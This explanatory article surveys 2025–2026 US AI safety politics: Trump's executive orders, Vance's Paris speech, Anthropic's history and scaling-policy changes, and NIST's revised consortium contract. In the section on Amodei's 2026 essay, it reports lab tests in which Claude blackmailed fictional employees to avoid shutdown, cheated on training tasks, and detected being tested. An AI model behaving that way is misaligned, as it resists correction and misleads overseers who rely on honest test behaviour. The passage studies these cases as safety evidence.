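# Wired's 2025 coverage of AI safety politics: Anthropic, the Trump administration and the dispute over AI risk

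## Wired, its two reporters and the change in US AI policy in early 2025

In 2025 the American technology magazine Wired covered a political fight in the United States over AI safety, the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting against their makers' intentions. In March Steven Levy published a long feature on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Will Knight reported on new instructions to scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body for testing AI models. This reference describes the articles through other people's accounts and the underlying documents. The articles followed an abrupt change in federal policy. President Donald Trump repealed his predecessor's main order on AI the day he returned to office, and three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about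 AI safety.

### The magazine and its reporters

Wired started in 1993 as a magazine about Silicon Valley, and the publisher Condé Nast bought it in 1998. Its coverage of Washington is newer. Katie Drummond, who became global editorial director in 2023, hired three reporters and two editors for a politics team ahead of the 2024 election, according to an Associated Press story that Newsday carried in February 2025. She expected them to write about disinformation, but they ended up writing about Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was cutting the federal workforce, and the young engineers who had gained access to government systems. Wired gained 62,500 new US subscribers in two weeks that February. By June 2026 it had more than 500,000 paying subscribers (Tobitt, 2026, *Wired launching forum-style app as added subscriber benefit*).

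The same stories drew criticism from the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, who accused the magazine of "doxxing" DOGE staff, that is, exposing them to harassment. Jennifer Grygiel, who studies social media at Syracuse University, answered that the staff were working for the government. Drummond said Wired was simply reporting and was not part of any resistance. *No Fanboys Need Apply* (Greenwell, 2026), an admiring profile, describes a staff who think technology journalism exists to hold powerful companies and people to account, and who are unpopular with many in the industry for it. Readers on both sides therefore already had an opinion of Wired when they read its AI coverage, but those opinions are not evidence of whether a particular article was accurate.

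Levy, Wired's editor at large, writes long narrative accounts of technology companies and the people who run them. He has contributed to the magazine since it began. His website lists books on Google, Facebook, the Macintosh and the iPod, as well as *Hackers* (1984), on early computer culture, and *Artificial Life* (1992), which he says drew some engineers into AI. Such work depends on companies granting access. Levy was one of four journalists Apple allowed to try the first iPhone before its release in 2007. Readers get the founders' own view of what they are doing in detail, but the founders keep a good deal of control over what the reporter sees.

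Knight is a senior writer who covers AI, mostly in news reports and occasionally in features, such as a 2023 piece on the military's use of autonomous machines. When Wired hired him, Talking Biz News reported that he had moved from New Scientist to MIT Technology Review in 2008. Stanford HAI's short biography, *Will Knight*, lists China's AI boom among his earlier subjects. In an October 2023 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, he said the questions he cares about often come down to the power of particular companies, international relations and the rights of individuals. He doubted that human-level AI was close. He also doubted that Washington would regulate much, because the government wanted the technology to take off, and said much of what passed for regulation felt to him like theater.

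### Safety, doomers and accelerationists

In that interview, Knight described one division among people who worry about AI. Those warning of long-term dangers, including human extinction, had pushed aside researchers who had spent years on bias and misinformation. Knight thought this was a potential problem because the nearer harms were the ones for which someone might hold a company responsible. In Washington, "AI safety" usually meant the more drastic dangers, though it could also include misuse of existing systems.

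A "doomer" is someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy or disempower humanity. The word is usually hostile and is used mostly by people who think the fear is overblown. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". Many people called doomers dislike the label because it suggests that they have given up or oppose the technology altogether, when a good number of them build AI for a living. *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a retrospective column published by Platformer in 2026, applies the insult to the administration itself.

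An accelerationist wants AI developed as fast as possible and sees most regulation as the greater danger. Some technologists proudly call themselves accelerationists, while others are given the label by observers. Hausenloy (2025), an essay by an independent AI policy researcher, applies it to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and his firm Andreessen Horowitz, and to Meta and Nvidia, which have a commercial interest in fast development whatever their philosophy.

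The labels are less predictive than the people who use them suppose. Musk, for example, is a doomer by the usual definition, because he has put the chance of AI "killing everyone" at 10 to 20 percent. But he also owns the AI company xAI, and in early 2025 he was among the president's closest allies.

### From the repeal to the Paris summit

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, on October 30, 2023. According to Platformer, Biden instructed AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

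Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which rescinded 78 orders and memoranda. The AI order is item (ggg), listed between orders on COVID-19 vaccination requirements and sanctions connected with the West Bank. In his statement of purpose, Trump complained about diversity programs, the border, inflation and climate policy, but did not mention AI. He told two of his policy councils to review what the government had done under the revoked orders. The document shows almost nothing about what he wanted in place of Biden's AI policy.

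Three days later he supplied something closer to a policy. Executive Order 14179, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave three purposes for that dominance: human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He also called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The practical instructions were these:

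- Within 180 days, which meant by late July, the president's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security were to deliver an action plan for achieving the policy.
- The same officials were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, starting immediately. Where an action conflicted with the new policy, the agency responsible was to suspend, revise or rescind it, as the law allowed, and to grant exemptions in the meantime.
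- Within 60 days the White House budget office was to revise two memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18, to fit the new policy.

In the order, Trump made dominance the test for Biden's projects and left officials to decide which ones failed it. He did not abolish any agency or forbid any research, and the order does not contain the word "safety" or name the AI Safety Institute. The phrase about ideological bias also widened the dispute. In 2023 Knight had seen the people worried about bias and the people worried about catastrophe as competitors for attention, and now the administration had doubts about both groups.

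Later accounts often confuse the two orders, and Trump has done so himself. In the December 2025 order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he had revoked Biden's policy "pursuant to" Order 14179. But Order 14148 had revoked it on January 20, as Trump reported in a legally required letter to the Speaker of the House dated March 17, 2025. Order 14179 also refers to Biden's order as already revoked. Order 14148 removed the legal basis for Biden's program, and Order 14179 directed officials to address what agencies had already built on it.

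Vance presented the new policy to its first big audience at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11. Governments had begun these summits to discuss AI safety after the rise of tools like ChatGPT, but by 2025 safety was becoming less of a focus, as Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR. Vance opened by saying he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he made four points in about fifteen minutes. He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States the partner of choice for other countries. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said AI had to stay free of ideological bias and not be used for censorship. Finally, he said the administration would pursue growth that favored workers, whom AI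 would make more productive and would "never replace".

Vance's widely quoted line, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", came in a passage about energy. He said that future would be won by building, from reliable power plants to chip factories, and he scolded European governments for driving industry and dependable electricity away. He closed more softly, saying that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". He also compared AI to a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, which was dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool of liberty and prosperity in the right ones. The only dangers he named from the technology itself were bias, censorship and its use by hostile governments, and he proposed nothing to deal with accidents or loss of control.

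Vance's most substantial argument against safety rules concerned motive. He said the people who press hardest for regulation are very often companies that already lead the market, and that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whom the rules would benefit. Economists call this worry regulatory capture, and it is reasonable, because a large firm can absorb compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. But whether a rule favors incumbents depends on the rule, and Vance didn't discuss a particular one. Some incumbents also oppose regulation. Hausenloy places Meta and Nvidia, two of the largest companies, among its opponents. If commercial interest discredits a company that asks for safety rules, it should equally discredit one that lobbies against them.

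Vance then declined to sign the summit's final statement, Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treated the speech as a sign of a widening three-way rift over AI. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of precautionary regulation in favor of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may build new things without first asking the government. Platformer columnist Casey Newton saw "dangerous negligence" in a policy that amounted to waiting to see what happened. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

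Other governments besides Washington contributed to the change of mood. President Emmanuel Macron of France, the summit's host, called the moment "a time of innovation and acceleration". *The world is giving up on AI safety* (Lee, 2025) opens with that remark. After the summit, Britain announced that it would drop "safety" from the name of its own institute, according to Axios. The American institute's staff had not been invited to Paris, and within about a week of the speech Axios reported plans to fire many of them.

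### The factions around the administration

None of this was certain when Trump won the election. He had said little about AI safety during the campaign, as Lee pointed out the day after the Paris speech, and he had prominent supporters on both sides of the issue. In his April 2025 essay in the online magazine UnHerd, Hausenloy tried to sort those supporters into accelerationists, national security hawks and a populist right. He read Vance's speech as an attempt to balance the three groups, offering deregulation to technology companies, a hard line on foreign adversaries to the hawks and "a seat at the table" to workers.

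Hausenloy judged that the accelerationists had the most power over White House policy and perhaps the least understanding of what was coming. They had money; he puts the technology giants' reported federal lobbying in 2024 at a record $61.5 million, with one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. They also argued that environmental groups had once made similarly grave claims about nuclear power, that the regulation that followed had crippled the industry, and that AI should not go the same way. Andreessen had gone further in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, dismissing the fear that AI might kill people as a "category error" because, he argued, AI is only math, code and computers. That argument works against the idea of a machine that hates us, but it doesn't address safety researchers' more ordinary worry that a capable program could do great damage while pursuing a badly specified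 goal or when somebody misuses it. Hausenloy expected the accelerationists to argue increasingly that regulation amounts to surrender to China.

The hawks started from China. They included Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, and had an ally outside government in Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who supported export restrictions to keep the United States ahead. Hausenloy divides them by strategy. Some wanted to speed America up by clearing away permits and rules, or even through a government-led "Manhattan Project" for superintelligent AI. Others wanted to slow China down through export controls, secrecy about how companies train their models, and penalties for sharing restricted information. They differ over how dangerous advanced AI would be in American hands. Those who see only a race will want to speed America up, but anyone who thinks the winner might lose control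 of its own systems has a reason to slow every country down. At the far end of this camp, Hausenloy puts those who would accept limits on American development in return for a verifiable agreement with China.

The hawks could win arguments against the accelerationists, as when the administration put strict export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip days before the essay appeared. The hawks also had a use for the AI Safety Institute because, according to Hausenloy, slowing China down involves rigorous national security testing of AI systems, which he says was the institute's mandate at the time.

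The populist right was the faction more wary of AI companies than of regulators. Tucker Carlson, the former Fox News host, called AI a threat to human civilization and asked on Joe Rogan's podcast, "Why not just blow up the data centers?" Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, predicted machines far more intelligent and powerful than humans. Hausenloy saw behind the broadcasters religious traditionalists, who regarded the attempt to build "machine gods" as close to heresy, and workers who remembered what globalization had done to manufacturing towns and expected automation to do the same. Both groups distrusted the well-paid, liberal young engineers in California who were building the technology. They shared some conclusions with AI doomers, but reached them through concerns about faith, jobs and family life, and seldom through the technical arguments of AI safety researchers.

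It is hard to tell from the essay how much this faction mattered in early 2025. Hausenloy calls it dormant in formal policy circles, and the quotations from Carlson and Bannon show that the hostility existed, but not how many Trump voters shared it or whether anyone in the White House was listening. His account is also one writer's view, and he was recommending a policy, a deal with China modeled on nuclear arms agreements. He thought Musk might have been a moderating influence on the president on AI, but by April Musk appeared to be on his way out. Effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and paid for much of the early work on AI safety, had helped shape Biden's approach, but Hausenloy wrote that they were "an afterthought" in Trump's Washington.

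## Steven Levy's March 2025 feature on Anthropic

Wired published Steven Levy's "If Anthropic Succeeds, a Nation of Benevolent AI Geniuses Could Be Born" on March 28, 2025, about six weeks after Vance's speech in Paris. According to the blogger jsr6720's notes on the article, *WIRED coverage of Anthropic's ambitions*, Levy gave a short history of the company and its split from OpenAI, and described the work of Amanda Askell, an early employee with a doctorate in philosophy who looks after Claude's personality. She had concluded that an AI should be flexible and not come across as morally rigid.

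Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario is its chief executive and Daniela is its president. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had personal conflicts. Many of Anthropic's first hires were effective altruists, and Levy's discussion of them caused more trouble than any other part of his feature.

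### The quarrel over effective altruism

When Levy raised the subject, Daniela Amodei replied, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism". She said she did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that it was "not a theme of the organization or anything". Levy pointed out, however, that Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had cofounded one of the movement's best-known funders and had joined Anthropic that January, and that Askell's former husband, William MacAskill, is one of the movement's originators.

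People on Twitter found the quotations bizarre, and an author on the movement's online forum responded by listing further ties. Dario Amodei had once shared a house with Karnofsky. He was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate part of one's income, and Askell was the 67th. Three of the movement's largest funders, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, had invested early in Anthropic. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body with a say in who sits on the company's board. One of its three trustees at the time ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the other two had links to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky cofounded.

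The forum author complained that the executives had been evasive about things anyone could look up, and so trusted Anthropic less to be honest when more was at stake. The author did not object to their declining the label. An Anthropic employee replied that the quotations, in isolation, gave "a pretty misleading picture" of the company and were not something the employee would have said. The employee identified as an effective altruist and knew many colleagues who did too, but thought many of the critics were uncharitable, because it is very hard to look good when a journalist is searching your past statements for the most damning ones.

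The employee's view seems about right. Daniela Amodei can decide whether to call herself an effective altruist, and a company of that size can employ many effective altruists without being run as part of the movement. But "outdated" is harder to defend as a description of a movement whose leading organization supplied one of the company's trustees. Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction had given people a reason to distance themselves from effective altruism, and the forum author suspected that doing so was a deliberate communications decision. In a later interview, Daniela Amodei compared herself to someone whose views overlap with a political ideology but who has no political affiliation, which is closer to what the record supports.

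### A country of geniuses

Levy's title echoes a phrase of Dario Amodei's, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, used it to sum up what he calls powerful AI. He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer, and he defined it by six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
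- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body, but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
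- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some specially trained for particular jobs.

Intelligence alone would make such a model a good adviser. It could also replace an employee, because it could work unsupervised for weeks, and its owner could copy it to create a workforce. One million copies running at ten times human speed would do 10 million person-years of thinking in a calendar year. At a hundred times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, they would do 100 million.

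Nobody would get ten million years' worth of results, however. Amodei borrows the economic idea of marginal returns to a factor of production. For example, an air force that is short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He expects abundant intelligence to be limited by shortages of other things in the same way. More intelligence would not make cells grow or animals age faster. Some fields lack data, and particle physicists, who have plenty of theories, are waiting for experiments to choose between them. Chaotic systems would stay unpredictable even to a very clever forecaster. Other constraints include physical limits and the slow pace at which laws and habits change.

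A hypothetical drug might take ten years to develop, with eight spent on thinking, design and analysis and two on waiting for cells and patients to respond. If AI did the thinking a hundred times faster, the eight years would shrink to about a month, but the project would still take a little over two years. That is about five times faster overall, and speeding up the thinking further would barely help. More copies of the AI would let a company pursue many drugs at once, but they would not shorten an experiment whose result the next one depends on. The figure of ten million also depends on counting each copy as a separate mind, but copies of one model may well share the same blind spots.

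Amodei allows for this in his forecast for biology. He guesses that powerful AI could make important discoveries arrive at least ten times faster. That would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years, a "compressed 21st century", though he is very skeptical of getting a century of progress in one year. He argues that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, account for most of the progress in the field, and that scientists could often have made them sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He also points out that the same few researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. But successful scientists also attract more money and better students, which weakens this last point.

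In Amodei's forecast, doctors would prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness. People might live to 150. The forecast assumes that the geniuses do what people want. Amodei says that his list rests on no rigorous methodology and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* nevertheless ranked the essay "among the most sophisticated and concrete treatments" of what it would mean for AI to go well.

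### The same country as a threat

In January 2026 Amodei dropped that condition. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he repeated his definition word for word and then asked readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state. In this scenario, a country of 50 million people appears somewhere in the world around 2027. All of them are more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, and they take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. By the earlier arithmetic, they would do 500 million person-years of thinking a year.

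Amodei says the adviser should worry about five things. The country might have hostile goals. It might be obedient and help terrorists cause destruction on a scale they could never manage alone. A dictator or a rogue company might own it and use it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it might put masses of people out of work or radically concentrate wealth. Finally, the speed of change might destabilize societies in unforeseen ways. He thinks a competent official would call the situation perhaps the most serious national security threat in a century, and complains that many American policymakers deny that AI poses any risk.

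Amodei disagrees with people who think disaster is inevitable. They reason that developers train a model to pursue many different goals, that gaining power helps with almost any goal, and that the model will therefore learn to seek power generally and eventually take it from humans. Amodei replies that they treat a conceptual argument as proof. He says they assume a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and personas from the text they learn from. He accepts a more modest version of the worry, because training is unpredictable and produces many strange behaviors. In a very capable model, some of those could be both persistent and destructive.

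His evidence comes partly from Claude. In one laboratory test, researchers told Claude it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. In another, Claude cheated on its training tasks after Anthropic had told it not to, decided it must be a bad person, and began to behave badly in other ways. Critics say such experiments entrap the model. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers notice only afterwards, and that the cheating experiment used real training environments. His answer is good for the cheating experiment but weaker for the blackmail test, which shows what a model can do in a contrived situation, not how often anything similar would happen in use.

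This is why Askell's work matters to the "benevolent" in Levy's title. Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution, a document describing the values and character it wants Claude to have. The company explains its reasons at length instead of simply listing forbidden acts, because it believes a stable character will carry over to situations no list covers. Amodei thought it feasible that by the end of 2026 Claude would almost never go against the spirit of that document. But he admitted that one of Anthropic's models could detect when it was being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than it appears.

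### The race to the top

If the technology might be this dangerous, a company that fears it needs a reason to build it. Anthropic's reason is what Amodei calls the race to the top. His fullest recent account is in an essay published on November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many actors can build powerful AI, so one company's refusal will not prevent it.
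2. The size of the danger depends on how developers build, test and restrain their systems.
3. A company that takes care and still succeeds commercially will lead its rivals to adopt its safety practices.
4. The safety gained this way outweighs the harm that the company does by speeding up the competition.
5. So the world is safer with Anthropic in it than it would be without.

Amodei describes how other companies copy Anthropic's practices. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques, which other companies can use. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. He has seen this from inside one company and gives no figures.

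The history of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, provides better evidence for the copying. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, before any other company had such a framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them. Other companies might have written such rules anyway, but many modeled theirs on Anthropic's.

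The weak point is the claim that the gains outweigh the acceleration. Amodei concedes "a real tension here" because a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but also speeds up the field by being ahead. He says Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall. But nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so the record can at best show whether the company makes real sacrifices for safety and whether its rivals then follow.

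### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. A footnote contained an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened the clause so that it could relax its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones.

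On February 24, 2026, during its conflict with the Pentagon, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on every developer. If one stopped to add safeguards while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

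Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He granted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund are less forgiving because Anthropic never corrected it.

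Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. Its main new commitments were to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and to report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. Stronger protections, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July.

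Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later took a mildly favorable view of it. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had never expected the company to pause, and the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level. They preferred honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework".

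Anthropic's reasoning here is hard to reconcile with the race to the top. The old policy set a high standard that the company would lower only if others fell short, while the new one sets a lower standard that it will raise if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. A company that waits for its rivals before taking the most demanding precautions cannot lead them to higher standards. The two positions are consistent only if the race to the top works for precautions that are easy to take, such as publishing a framework or a safety technique, and fails for those that could make a company fall behind. Rules that bind every company would solve that problem, and Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to obtain them than its own argument required.

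### November 2026

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company has used its reputation for safety to court investors and staff, "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and lobbied for self-serving regulation. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

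*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists an unusual range of signers: safety researchers, open-source advocates, AI ethicists and accelerationists. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. The signatures show how widely people distrust Anthropic, but not that they distrust it for the same reasons, since people who want AI stopped and people who want it sooner can both dislike a company that asks for regulation while trying to win the AI race.

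Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but hardly quietly, since it explained the change in the policy itself and Kaplan discussed it with TIME. The charge about self-improving AI is harder to dismiss. In January Amodei had written that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up work on its next models, and that AI might be able to build the next generation autonomously in a year or two. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic the "most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company was trying to show that it is possible "to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and that it remained true to its vision.

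Eleven days after the stock market debut, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better alignment, so that the model more reliably does what its makers intend, and better security against theft of the model (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the delay, which Amodei called very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

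Amodei also announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit the speed of self-improvement and the general pace of development. He wanted states to remain free to go further than a federal law in most areas. He still considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian governments might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great.

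The delay is the best recent evidence that Anthropic will give up something valuable for safety without waiting for its rivals. In February, the company had said it could not promise to do this. The delay also answers part of the statement's complaint about racing. But Anthropic chose the length and conditions itself and can end the delay at any time. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the more basic objection that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but barely argues for it. This criticism matters because the case for building AI carefully depends on care being enough.

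In early December, it was also too early to tell whether competitors would slow down in response. Altman had already said in November that the moment called for more caution, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Anthropic will face shareholder pressure against future delays. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but the seven founders can dissolve it if they all agree and have the support of a majority of the voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could together neutralize the trust in a dispute over whether to hold back a model. Each founder's stake was by then worth more than $20 billion.

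## Will Knight's March 2025 report on the US AI Safety Institute

Will Knight reported in March 2025 on new instructions to scientists, which came in a revised contract from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency and home of the US AI Safety Institute. The trade publication Biometric Update covered the same change in *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, reporting that NIST had removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". The new version reportedly also asked for work on "ideological bias".

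### The institute and its consortium

The Commerce Department set up the institute in November 2023 at Biden's direction. Its staff were to evaluate advanced AI models, research better evaluation methods and publish guidance, according to an agreement between Commerce and the Department of Energy (2024). NIST writes guidelines and helps industry agree on voluntary standards but is not a regulator, so a company that ignored the institute's advice broke no law.

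Much of the expertise was to come from outside the government. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the notice that founded the consortium, invited companies, universities, nonprofits and other agencies to help build a "measurement science" for trustworthy AI. Members would develop benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, guidance on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and tools for authenticating digital content. More than 600 letters of interest arrived by mid-January 2024, and the consortium eventually grew to more than 280 organizations.

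Each consortium member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract to work with a federal laboratory on a shared project. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but federal law bars it from paying the partner. Members bring their own experts, data and models. NIST can decide what the consortium works on and who takes part, but the agreement provides no grant that NIST could withdraw from a university whose research it dislikes.

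### What the revised agreement changed

NIST sent members the updated agreement in early March 2025. Biometric Update reported that the previous version had strongly encouraged them to contribute technical work on discriminatory behavior in AI models, particularly related to gender, race, age or economic inequality.

NIST's public documents support the account of the deleted terms. The agency's 2023 notice listed 17 areas of expertise for members. Its current invitation to join, last updated in October 2026, lists 11. NIST removed AI safety, responsible AI, AI fairness, trustworthy AI, red-teaming, the study of how people and AI work together, and "socio-technical methodologies", and added only security vulnerabilities. It also replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the list, as in "Super Intelligence Metrology".

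The invitation and the contract are separate documents, however, and NIST did not revise all its documents at once. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), updated in June 2025, three months after the new agreement went out, still described the consortium's subject as "trustworthy and responsible AI".

The evidence on "ideological bias" is weaker. Biometric Update takes the phrase from Trump's January order on AI and presents it as the administration's aim, without quoting it from the agreement. In April, Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the president's directive to expunge such bias had "begun to reach government scientists and their public partners". That is consistent with a new clause in the contract, but also with other kinds of instruction. The phrase "ideological bias" does not appear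 in the current list of expertise.

The claim that the government ordered scientists to stop working on safety goes beyond the terms of the contract. Biometric Update comes close to that claim by saying that NIST was "instructing" scientists to remove the three terms from their objectives. An instruction from the agency is an order for a NIST employee, but a university or company in the consortium can refuse to sign, or sign and study fairness elsewhere at its own expense. Biometric Update does not identify any scientist whom NIST told to abandon a project. But an organization that wants to stay on good terms with the government may take the deletions as advice about which work is welcome, and change its research without being ordered to.

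It is hardest to establish whether the research itself changed. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in 2026 that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so there is little to compare. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, said officials expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August, which suggests that work had slowed or stopped. The FAQs do not explain the interruption. The new agreement might have caused it, but so might the loss of the institute's leadership or uncertainty about its future.

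The institute's taskforce on the national security risks of AI continued to expand after 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It brings together experts from the defense, energy and homeland security departments, among others. The government continued its own testing of dangerous capabilities after deleting "AI safety" from a contract with outside partners.

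### Two meanings of "bias"

The researchers encouraged by the old agreement used "bias" to mean discrimination, such as a hiring system ranking women below equally qualified men. A researcher can look for this by comparing results between groups. The administration used "bias" to mean political slant, such as a chatbot favoring one side's opinions. A researcher might test for that by asking the chatbot about contested subjects and comparing its answers.

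Both are real faults, and a model can have either without the other. But if an engineer adjusts the hiring system until it stops marking women down, a fairness researcher will think the engineer has removed a bias, while someone who regards the adjustment as social engineering will think the engineer has added one. This is why the administration could present removing "AI fairness" as a measure against bias, while its critics thought it would produce more bias.

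The administration argued that officials had used safety and fairness to impose their politics on a new industry. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, said in June 2025 that "censorship and regulations" had long been used "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. A public agency has good reason to keep contested social goals out of a technical contract. Lutnick's complaint about limits is weaker, because the institute's standards were voluntary.

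Biometric Update reported the opposing worry that AI systems would become more likely to discriminate if the government gave this work a lower priority, and that minorities and poorer people would suffer most. Whitford wrote that the directive raised doubts about how Republican priorities might shape the study of powerful AI systems, though she added that tension between science and politics was not new at NIST. Replacing "fairness" with "ideological bias" does not make a contract less political. Asking members to measure both ideological and discriminatory bias would have been more neutral.

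On July 23, 2025, Trump applied the administration's meaning to federal purchasing with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He directed agencies to buy only large language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as his main example of an ideology that distorts a model's answers. The order covers only federal purchases, but a company that sells much the same model to everyone has a reason to adjust it for all its customers.

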